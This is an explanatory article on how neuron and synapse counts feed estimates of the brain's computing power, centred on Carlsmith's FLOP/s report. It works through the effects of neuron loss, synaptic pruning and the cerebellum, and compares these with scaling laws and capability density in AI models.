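Suppose the mediodorsal thalamus contributes more when it has more synapses, and that each of its surviving neurons triples its number of synapses, as neurons in the neocortex seem to. Nobody has counted synapses there at both ages, but the total would then change by a factor of

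0.57 × 3 ≈ 1.7

The nucleus would have 70% more synapses than at birth despite losing 43% of its neurons. If it had kept all its neurons and each had gained as many synapses as the surviving neurons did, it would have three times as many as at birth. An adult could therefore be more capable than a newborn even if every lost neuron would have been useful. Comparing newborns with adults doesn't show whether the lost neurons would have been useful, useless or harmful.

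Synapses can't explain the whole difference in ability either. A two-year-old has a higher density of synapses in the prefrontal cortex than an adult does, and probably about as many neurons in the neocortex, but is much worse at planning and reasoning. One difference is that the two-year-old has less myelin. *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* notes that myelination begins before birth and continues into late adolescence, and that white matter often keeps changing until about age 30.

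More myelin generally means faster signals. In young male rats, the myelinated part of a tract leading to the prefrontal cortex more than tripled in area between days 15 and 43, and signals sped up, according to *Myelination of Axons Corresponds with Faster Transmission Speed in the Prefrontal Cortex*. In people, *Lifespan development of EEG alpha and aperiodic component sources* estimated signal delays from the brain waves of 1,965 participants and found that shorter delays were associated with higher myelin levels, which were measured separately.

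An adult has also had decades to learn. Someone raised without language or schooling would do far worse on most tests than a typical adult, whatever their neuron count. To isolate the effect of neuron number, researchers would have to change only the number of neurons in animals of the same age and experience, which is very hard. When researchers kept Cajal-Retzius cells alive in mice, for example, the extra cells changed the dendrites and synapses of the neurons around them.

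## How are neurons and synapses turned into an estimate of computing power?

The usual approach is to multiply the number of synapses in the brain by how often each one receives a signal, then by the number of arithmetic operations a computer would need to reproduce the signal's effect. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gets a range of 10^13 (10 trillion) to 10^17 (100 quadrillion) operations per second this way. The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, because nobody knows any of the three numbers precisely.

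Joseph Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The organisation wanted to know when AI might match human abilities, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra used his analysis in a forecast. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He modelled the brain's signals, scaled up from parts of the brain that computers can imitate, asked how much computation the brain's energy supply allows, and considered how much information the brain moves around.

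### What would count as enough?

Carlsmith asked how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The computer only has to produce equally good results from the same information in the same time, whether or not it is conscious. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week.

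The estimate is an amount of computing power that would be enough to do what the brain does. It isn't a count of the brain's own operations, since neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, or the computing power needed to simulate the brain's biology, much of which may make no difference to the results. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available to study is made of steel. An engineer could work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do the steel's job, but no particular number is "equivalent" to the steel, and a cleverer design might need far fewer.

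### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. It models the signals that pass between cells and ignores anything inside a cell that doesn't affect them. The total is

FLOP/s = signals at synapses + firing of neurons + learning + other signals

The cost of the signals at synapses is

number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per signal

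At the low end, this gives

10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

and at the high end

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The number of synapses comes from rounding the neuron count to 100 billion and assuming 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, which gives 10^14 to 10^15. The lower total matches the estimate of 100 trillion dendritic spines in the cortex. The higher total is hard to reconcile with the cerebellum, because if its 69 billion granule cells have four inputs each, the brain's other 17 billion neurons would need an average of about 59,000 inputs to reach 10^15. That is roughly twice the highest estimate for a large pyramidal cell in the upper layers of the human cortex, so the true number of synapses is probably closer to 10^14.

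Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but each signal uses energy, which limits the average rate. From the energy available, Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex fire an average of 0.16 times a second. When he deliberately understated the energy each signal uses, he still got only 0.94. If they fired an average of 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Direct recordings often give higher rates, but they may miss neurons that rarely fire. Carlsmith therefore uses 0.1 to 1 signals a second. A figure for the cortex is appropriate because the cortex probably has most of the brain's synapses.

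The low figure of one FLOP per signal is based on a very simple model of a synapse, in which each signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can reproduce this with one addition. In a real synapse, the effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 covers that and leaves some room for other complications.

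### Modelling neurons and learning

A computer model also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, so this might seem cheap by comparison. But a synapse costs something only when a signal arrives, which happens once a second or less, whereas the model may have to update every neuron 1,000 times a second or more. The cost depends heavily on how detailed the model of a neuron is:

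| Model of a neuron | Computation needed | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 FLOP every millisecond | About 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | About 10^17 |
| Seven-layer artificial network | About 20 million FLOP every millisecond | About 2 × 10^21 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses equations for the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich's model reduces these to two but can still reproduce many firing patterns. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary, so he uses it as his upper limit.

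The last row is the network that Beniaguev and colleagues used to imitate a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith treats it as a sign that his range could be too low, but not a strong one, because it comes from a single study and the network may have been larger and more precise than necessary.

Learning adds to the computation needed, because experience changes the strength of synapses. One simple rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per change. The standard way of training artificial networks requires about as many additional FLOP as running them. Slower changes should add little. In one study, adult mice lost and gained only 3 to 5% of their dendritic spines in two weeks. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal for learning, the same as for transmission, but considers this one of his most uncertain figures.

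He expects other kinds of signal to add little to the estimate, including those from glia and from neuropeptides, chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells. These signals tend to be slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than ordinary signals, so they should take less computing power to model, though they may be important to how the brain works.

Synaptic signaling, neuron firing and learning could each require up to 10^17 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^17 in total. Carlsmith still gives 10^17 as the top of his range because he rounds to the nearest power of ten.

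### How much does the number of neurons matter?

Synapses are the main input to the estimate, unless the computer has to update every neuron thousands of times a second. Sarpeshkar assumes that it needs to do this calculation only when a neuron fires. At 1,200 FLOP each time, the cost for the whole brain would be at most

100 billion × 1 × 1,200 = 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s

or about a thousandth of the upper estimate for synapses. In that case, the number of neurons matters mostly because it helps researchers estimate the number of synapses. If they could count the synapses directly, they would hardly need it.

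If every neuron needs constant updating, the neuron count matters more, but relying on it alone can be misleading. A model that uses the same computing power to update each neuron would devote 80% of the computing power for updates to the cerebellum's granule cells, which receive less than 1% of the brain's synapses. The estimate should therefore depend on the type of neuron as well as the number.

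Better neuron counts would make little difference to estimates of the brain's computing power. Estimates of the number of neurons in the average human brain differ by a factor of two, while Carlsmith's range for computing power covers a factor of 10,000.

### Scaling up from the retina

Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in the 1980s with the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10^9 calculations a second, then multiplied by 100,000 to get 10^14 for the whole brain.

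The retina detects edges and motion, which Moravec assumed was its job, but it also anticipates where moving objects will go, adapts to different light levels and signals when something expected fails to appear. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of the longer report, compares his estimate with the computing power needed by newer artificial networks that predict the retina's signals. Applied to the whole retina, these networks might need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate.

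There is also no agreed way to scale an estimate for the retina up to the whole brain. The ratio of brain to retina ranges from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, energy use, neurons or synapses. Moravec's figure for the retina therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain, while the newer networks give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives the higher range little weight because the networks may use far more computation than the retina's job requires.

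He also tried the visual cortex, using EfficientNet-B2, an artificial network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s to match the ten images a second that people can recognise. Carlsmith's middle estimate assumes that fully matching human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s. It also assumes that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. The task would then use 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, which gives

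10^12 / 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s

10^12 / 0.0001 = 10^16 FLOP/s

Carlsmith calls his figures for the extra computation and the share of the visual cortex "very made-up". With other plausible values, he gets estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

The neuron count directly affects this estimate, and the cerebellum again distorts it. Leaving out the cerebellum's neurons would raise the visual cortex's share of the neuron count about fivefold and cut the whole-brain estimate to about a fifth.

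### What the brain's energy supply allows

The limit method looks for a maximum. According to Landauer's principle, a rule in physics, erasing one bit of information uses at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

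20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second

If each FLOP erases eight bits, an ideal computer with the same energy supply could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s.

This isn't a strict limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. In theory, a system can perform very complex calculations while erasing very few bits, so a conventional computer might need more than 10^21 FLOP/s to do what the brain does on 20 watts. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, partly because several experts were confident that real neurons use far more energy than the theoretical minimum.

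### Why do other estimates differ?

Many earlier estimates used the same multiplication as Carlsmith with different numbers. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle assumed 10^15 synapses and ten signals a second, which gives 10^16 operations. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed half as many synapses, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal:

5 × 10^14 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

If the rate were one signal a second, Bostrom's result would fall to 2.5 × 10^15. These estimates share a method, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that the method is right.

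In 2008, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at various levels of detail. Their figures range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for one that tracks the random behaviour of individual molecules. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation thought the necessary level of detail lay between a network of individual firing neurons (10^18) and a model that includes the cell's chemistry (10^25). Carlsmith notes that the participants are unlikely to be typical of experts in general.

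Even the estimate of 10^18 for a network of firing neurons is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. Such estimates can be higher partly because many simulations update every synapse at every step, whether or not a signal has arrived. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 1,000 steps a second, this takes 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second. Carlsmith's method counts only the 10^13 to 10^15 signals that arrive each second.

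### What did Carlsmith conclude?

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. He found the arguments that his main range is too high more convincing than those that it is too low. For example, many neurons may carry similar information, so a computer might not have to model each one. He also pointed out that it is easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary.

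He stresses that these are rough personal judgements in a field with no consensus. The experts he spoke to may also have been more sympathetic to low estimates than neuroscientists in general.

His conclusion also doesn't account for how hard it is to create the software. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power was not the main obstacle. Training an AI system also takes far more computation than running it. A chip that can perform 10^15 FLOP/s therefore isn't an artificial brain. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, reaches that speed and costs around $40,000.

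### How do researchers use the estimate?

In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, the research organisation Epoch AI uses Carlsmith's figure to estimate how much computation it takes to replace a human worker. For the hardest tasks, Epoch starts with 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. It then raises this to 10^24 because the brain is very efficient, and allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction.

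This adjustment greatly changes the results. GATE assumes that about 10^28 FLOP a year were available to run AI systems at the start of 2025. If the systems had been capable of the hardest tasks, this would have been enough for 10,000 digital workers at Epoch's figure, or about 300,000 at Carlsmith's. Epoch also describes 10^15 as what the brain "does the equivalent of", although Carlsmith deliberately avoided estimating an equivalent. Epoch then adjusts the figure upwards, whereas Carlsmith thought the stronger arguments supported a lower one.

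Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses the figure to estimate how many AI systems with mind-like traits, such as stable goals and a personality, could exist in future:

number of minds = total computing power × share used for minds / computing power per mind

In a moderate scenario for 2050, the world has 3.25 × 10^25 FLOP/s of computing power for AI. If 0.1% of it runs digital minds and each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, there could be 32.5 million of them at once. Across Carlsmith's full range of estimates for the brain, that number would vary from 325,000 to 3.25 billion.

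Shiller also considers smaller requirements, since a person might need only a tenth of the brain or less to have a mind. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but contributes little to mental life. For a mouse, he suggests dividing the human figure by 1,000, because mice have about a thousandth as many neurons. That gives 10^12 FLOP/s, although his table lists 7 × 10^13. Scaling by neuron count also doesn't account for human cortical neurons tending to have more synapses than those of rodents.

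Future digital minds may not resemble brains at all, so Shiller compares these figures with Llama-3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. He estimates the cost of processing 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second at two FLOP per parameter for each token:

2 × 405 billion × 100 ≈ 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s

He gives the result as 8 × 10^14, which appears to be an arithmetic error. The correct figure is less than a tenth of Carlsmith's 10^15.

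In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), the brain is a unit for measuring how much computing a civilisation could do. Sharma takes 10^16 FLOP/s as the middle of a range from 10^15 to 10^17. If humanity used its entire energy supply for computing, at 10^12 FLOP per joule, it could run

(2 × 10^13 watts × 10^12) / 10^16 = 2 billion brain-equivalents

Using Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the same computers would count as 20 billion brain equivalents. Sharma accepts an uncertainty of at least a factor of ten and doesn't claim that 10^16 FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind.

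### Is FLOP/s the right unit?

FLOP/s measures only one of the things a computer needs, and a chip's FLOP/s depends on how precise each operation is. Shiller lists the speed of Nvidia's B200 chip as 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and 1.8 × 10^16 with 4-bit numbers. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip is 25 times too slow at 64 bits but 18 times faster than necessary at 4 bits. Carlsmith thinks 8 bits would probably be enough, because researchers estimate that a synapse's strength carries only a few bits of information. AI chips are also fast mainly when they apply the same operation to a lot of data at once, and the brain's activity is less uniform than that.

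A computer also needs enough memory. When Izhikevich simulated a brain, storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recalculated the connections at every step.

Moving data can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. If a computer stores the strength of each synapse in one byte and reads it whenever a signal arrives, 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second would require it to read 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second. Sharma gives the B200's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read stored data, as about 8 terabytes a second. The job would take between two and 125 chips, even though one chip could do all the additions. Memory bandwidth is less of a limit if a chip runs many copies of the same network, because it can use each value it reads for all of them.

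Carlsmith acknowledges that arithmetic is often not the main limit on AI and brain simulations. He chose FLOP/s partly because Cotra's forecast required it, and he assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to use all of its FLOP/s. His estimates therefore can't show whether a particular machine could match a brain.

His communication method, which he discusses only briefly, tries to account for the movement of information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain moves about as much information as Nvidia's V100 chip, or less. The V100 can perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, so if the brain balances computation and communication as the chip does, 10^14 FLOP/s or less might be enough to match the brain.

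The research group AI Impacts proposed measuring brain performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a test of how quickly a computer can search a large network by following the links between its points. If each signal at a synapse counts as following one link, the brain performs 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. At that ratio, the brain would correspond to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

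That is well above Carlsmith's central figure, but the two estimates start from similar numbers of signals at synapses. They differ mainly in how much computation they allow for each signal. AI Impacts allows 500 to 600 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. The higher range reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in eight supercomputers, and there is no particular reason to expect the brain to share that balance.

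## How much do neuron loss and pruning change the compute estimate?

Neuron loss in the mediodorsal thalamus changes the estimate by about 0.1%, and synaptic pruning changes it by roughly a factor of two. Both are small compared with Carlsmith's range.

Orders of magnitude make it easier to compare changes of such different sizes. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Carlsmith's range, a factor of 10,000, covers four. For any change to an estimate,

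orders of magnitude = log₁₀(new estimate / old estimate)

Doubling an estimate raises it by 0.3 orders of magnitude.

The calculations below are original arithmetic on published inputs, so none of the results is a published estimate. They start with an adult brain that has 10^14 synapses, each receiving one signal a second, and allow 10 FLOP per signal:

10^14 × 1 × 10 = 10^15 FLOP/s

All three inputs fall within the ranges that Carlsmith gives, and the result matches his central figure.

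| Change | Old estimate | New estimate | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the neurons lost from the thalamus | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.001 × 10^15 FLOP/s | +0.0004 |
| Double the synapses, as a generous childhood peak | 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | +0.3 |
| Double the synapses for the first 10–15 years of a lifetime's learning | 10^24 FLOP | 1.3–1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | +0.12 to +0.17 |
| Leave out the cerebellum, counting synapses | 10^15 FLOP/s | 0.94–0.997 × 10^15 FLOP/s | −0.03 to −0.001 |
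| Leave out the cerebellum, counting neurons | 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s | −0.7 |
| Vary the cost of a signal from 1 to 100 FLOP | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^14–10^16 FLOP/s | −1 to +1 |

### Restoring the lost neurons

The counts in *Excess of neurons in the human newborn mediodorsal thalamus* imply a loss of about 9.5 million neurons if they cover only one side of the brain. Suppose all of these neurons had survived, each with 10,000 synapses, the top of Carlsmith's range for an average neuron:

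9.5 million × 10,000 ≈ 10^11 synapses

That is a thousandth of the brain's 10^14. Carlsmith rounds his estimates to the nearest power of ten, so the change would not affect them.

Doubling the estimate would take 10 billion extra neurons of this kind, about a thousand times as many as the thalamus loses. Even if the basal ganglia, midbrain and pons had lost neurons in the same proportion, restoring all of the half a billion lost neurons would raise the estimate by only 5%.

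The cerebellum's growth after birth makes little difference either. Walløe and colleagues' counts imply a gain of about 63 billion granule cells during the first year. With four inputs each, these cells add 2.5 × 10^11 synapses, or 0.25% of the total. That is only two or three times the change from losing 9.5 million neurons in the thalamus.

### Using a child's synapses

According to BrainFacts' *Brain Primer*, a two-year-old has 50% more synapses than an adult, which would raise the estimate by 0.18 orders of magnitude. The table uses a factor of two because some cells in the prefrontal cortex have two to three times as many dendritic spines in childhood as in adulthood. Even tripling the number of synapses across the whole brain would raise the estimate by less than half an order of magnitude.

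A brain with twice as many synapses may not send twice as many signals, because each signal uses energy. Carlsmith notes that the brain's energy supply may rule out some combinations of high synapse counts and high firing rates. If a child had twice as many synapses as an adult but the child's neurons fired half as often, the compute estimate would be the same for both.

Basing the estimate on a newborn's brain would lower it, since the neocortex has only about a third as many synapses at birth as in adulthood. If the same were true of the whole brain, the estimate would rise sixfold (0.8 orders of magnitude) from birth to a childhood peak of twice the adult synapse count, even though the number of neurons in the neocortex hardly changes.

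A computer model might also have to work out which synapses to remove. If pruning removes 10^14 synapses over 15 years, it removes about 200,000 a second. Allowing a million FLOP for each one gives

200,000 × 1,000,000 = 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s

which is 0.02% of the total, in line with Carlsmith's view that slow changes to the brain's wiring add little.

### Learning over a lifetime

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI might transform the world included a "lifetime anchor", an estimate of how much computation it would take to simulate a brain from birth to adulthood. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains the calculation in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by 30 years, which she rounded to a billion seconds:

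10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

A billion seconds is nearly 32 years. If a child has twice as many synapses as an adult for the first 10 years, those years count double and the total rises by 10/32, or 31%. If the doubling lasts 15 years, the total rises by 47%.

Real synapse counts rise and fall more gradually. If the number of synapses starts at a third of the adult level, rises steadily to 1.5 times that level at age two and falls back to the adult level by 16, the lifetime total increases by only about 10%. If the number is instead double the adult level between the ages of three and eight, then falls steadily until 30, as the prefrontal spine counts suggest, the total increases by about 50%.

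Cotra made a much larger adjustment for other reasons. She multiplied the lifetime figure by a factor centred on 1,000, because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains. Many AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and human technologies tend to cost far more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Even after this adjustment, she gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, noting that it implied companies could probably have afforded to train a transformative AI by 2019, yet none had done so.

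Byrnes thinks the factor should be well below 1. He argues that Carlsmith's figure is already for a computer that imitates neurons, and that a computer running the brain's learning method directly would need less compute. He and Cotra therefore disagree by more than three orders of magnitude, while the extra childhood synapses add less than 0.2 orders of magnitude.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as the engineer's brain then does in a year. Doubling the synapses for the first 10 to 15 years would raise this ratio to between 30 and 35. For AI systems, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the ratio might be several hundred million, so pruning can't explain the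 gap between the human and AI ratios.

### Leaving out the cerebellum

The effect of leaving out the cerebellum depends on whether the estimate counts neurons or synapses. Simulating every neuron with the Izhikevich model, at 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, takes 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain and 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s without the cerebellum, which is 80% less.

An estimate based on synapses barely changes, because the granule cells' inputs make up only 0.3% of the baseline. Even if each of the 28 million Purkinje cells had another 200,000 synapses, the cerebellum would have only about 6 × 10^12 in all, or 6% of the baseline.

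Energy use fits the synapse-based result better. Carlsmith infers from published measurements that the cerebellum uses less than 10% of the brain's energy. Signalling accounts for much of the brain's energy use, so the cerebellum probably handles far less than 80% of the brain's signals.

A separate question is whether a computer would need an equivalent of the cerebellum. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence, but others born without one have serious problems with movement or thinking. Carlsmith includes the cerebellum in his estimate because he wants enough computing power for every task a brain can do, and some of those tasks, such as neurosurgery or calligraphy, may depend on it.

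Byrnes thinks the cerebellum mainly compensates for how slowly neurons send signals, a problem that computers don't have. If he is right, a computer could do without a cerebellum, but leaving it out would lower the synapse-based estimate by at most about 6%.

### Changing the cost of each signal

With the other inputs fixed, going from the low end to the high end of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP per signal raises the estimate from 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The number of synapses would have to increase 100-fold to have the same effect.

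Other writers go outside this range. Byrnes thinks one FLOP per signal is enough and suspects that even less is needed, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 to account for complicated interactions in the dendrites. They disagree about how much of a neuron's biology a computer needs to imitate, and a more accurate count of neurons or synapses would not settle that disagreement.

Carlsmith uses a computer chip to show how badly a count of components can mislead. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs through a billion cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle:

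(2 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The V100 can perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, so this estimate is 200,000 times too high. Carlsmith warns that the method can also underestimate compute if the model of each component leaves out something important.

### Is the adult brain the right benchmark?

The adult brain is the natural benchmark for running a system that already has an adult's abilities. It may be a worse guide to the size a network needs while learning those abilities, because a learning brain forms many connections that it later prunes.

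Even the childhood peak understates how many connections a brain tries, since some synapses form and disappear between one count and the next. If adult mice kept replacing 3 to 5% of their dendritic spines every two weeks, the rate mentioned earlier, then over 18 months, or 39 fortnights, the new spines would add up to

39 × 3–5% ≈ 120–200%

of the number present at any one time. Yet Zuo and colleagues, whose 2005 study Carlsmith cites for that rate, found that only 26% of spines in one part of the cortex had disappeared after 18 months. Most of the turnover must therefore involve spines that last only a short time, unless that region is unusually stable. These brief connections don't add much to the running cost, which depends on how many synapses exist at each moment. But they may help the brain find the connections worth keeping.

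Byrnes took a similar view of spare capacity in a 2024 correction to his post. He suggested that a learning system needs room for a huge number of possible ideas about the world, almost all of them false, in case evidence gradually builds up for one of them. After learning, it can discard the rest. He thinks this would explain why engineers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one.

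If this is also why children have extra synapses, an adult's synapse count underestimates the size of network needed for learning. The pruning experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest a correction, because a pruned model's performance depended on its average number of parameters during training. Applying the same rule to the brain would mean replacing the adult count with the average number of synapses from birth to about age 32. That average is 10 to 50% higher than the adult count, the same increase as for the lifetime total. So even if the developing brain is the better benchmark, the known surplus of synapses justifies only a small correction.

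The opposite view is that the pruned synapses did little, so the adult count is the better guide. In the memory model of Chechik and colleagues, the weakest synapses contribute much less to recall than the strongest. Children may also need extra synapses only because the brain can't tell in advance which ones will be useful, whereas an engineer who already knew the right connections could build only those.

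Byrnes's original argument implies that even the adult count is too high. He estimated that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a large language model, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculated that someone who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount.

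That is only 0.001 bits per synapse if the brain has 10^14 synapses, whereas Carlsmith cites a study which concluded that a single synapse can store at least 4.7 bits. Byrnes suggests that the brain needs many synapses for each bit because they also carry out calculations. For instance, each small patch of the visual cortex must learn to detect edges for itself, while an artificial network can use one set of parameters for the whole image.

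Byrnes became less confident in the figure of 10 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text of those books alone might take up 3 gigabytes. He raised his limit for the whole brain to 100 gigabytes, which is still only about 0.01 bits per synapse.

However, a synapse that stores little information may still be necessary. Byrnes reports Jacob Cannell's objection that a network with compressed memories may have to do more computation to use them. Removing synapses could then save memory without saving FLOP.

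Byrnes replied that the language model GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly but seems to need only a tenth as much computation as the brain for a comparable step of thinking. This is weak evidence, because he had to guess that a person takes about 0.3 seconds to produce one thought and that this is comparable to processing one token.

The two views of spare capacity are compatible, since extra connections could be essential during learning and mostly unnecessary afterwards. Adam Marblestone, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might have all its neurons and synapses because they make it more likely to find a solution while learning (summarised in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*). If so, an estimate based on the adult count could overstate the compute needed to run a trained system and understate the compute needed to train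 one.

Neither Byrnes nor Marblestone based his argument on childhood pruning. A direct test would be to raise animals whose brains grow only the adult number of synapses, with no surplus to prune, and see whether they learn as well as normal animals.

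## Has size predicted what AI systems can do?

Among AI models built the same way, larger ones perform better by fairly predictable amounts. Size is a much poorer guide when comparing models from different years, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from smaller networks. AI is a useful second test of the objection to neuron counts because engineers can change a network's size while holding other things fixed.

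### How much does a larger network help?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data or its compute. The loss formula that Jin and colleagues applied to pruned models is one example. The part of the loss that depends on size is

A / N^α

where N is the number of parameters. Suppose α is 0.3. Doubling the parameters then shrinks this part by 19%. Halving it takes ten times as many parameters, and halving it again takes a hundred times as many. The rest of the loss depends on the amount of training text and on how unpredictable the text is, so extra parameters don't reduce it.

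Test scores also show diminishing returns. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. They modelled the score as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. With their average value of 0.168 for k, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 to the score. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

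Larger networks may do better partly because the concepts they represent overlap less, as Scott Alexander suggested for brains with more neurons.

In 2022, researchers at the AI company DeepMind showed that a smaller network can beat a larger one. They trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Their earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but had seen only 300 billion tokens. A common approximation for training compute is

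FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives about 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla and 5 × 10^23 for Gopher. The two models therefore cost about the same to train, but Chinchilla did better on most tests with a quarter of the parameters.

Developers had been following a 2020 scaling law that favoured larger networks over more text, but the Chinchilla team recommended increasing parameters and text in equal proportion. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), later researchers traced the 2020 law's error partly to the small networks used in the original experiments.

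### Capability per parameter

Smaller models have continued to overtake larger ones. To measure this, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined

capability density = parameters a reference model would need / parameters the model has

A model with a density of 2 does as well as a reference model twice its size. The reference models all share one design and one training method. This measure is unrelated to neuron density. In February 2024, for example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters roughly matched one with 7 billion that had come out four months earlier, so the smaller model's density was nearly three times as high.

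The published version of the study covers 51 open models, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. Between February 2023 and April 2025, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months, an 11-fold increase each year. Xiao and colleagues found that pruning or otherwise compressing a finished model usually lowered its density.

The trend may overstate the improvement in general ability, because developers can tune models to do well on popular tests. Running costs also suggest slower progress. A model that needs an eleventh of the parameters should need about an eleventh of the computation for each token. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance only to about a third each year. Newer models often produce more tokens before they answer, which may explain part of the difference.

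Some abilities still depend heavily on size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on about 1,300 facts that they could not work out by reasoning, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

Li also checked whether newer models know more facts for their size. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a given size should have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training can apparently teach a small network to reason, but it can't enable the network to store an unlimited number of unrelated facts.

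The 91% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. Dropping them tends to make scores follow size more closely. Even so, the link between size and scores is far stronger than the one between brain volume and IQ, where volume accounts for about 6% of the variation.

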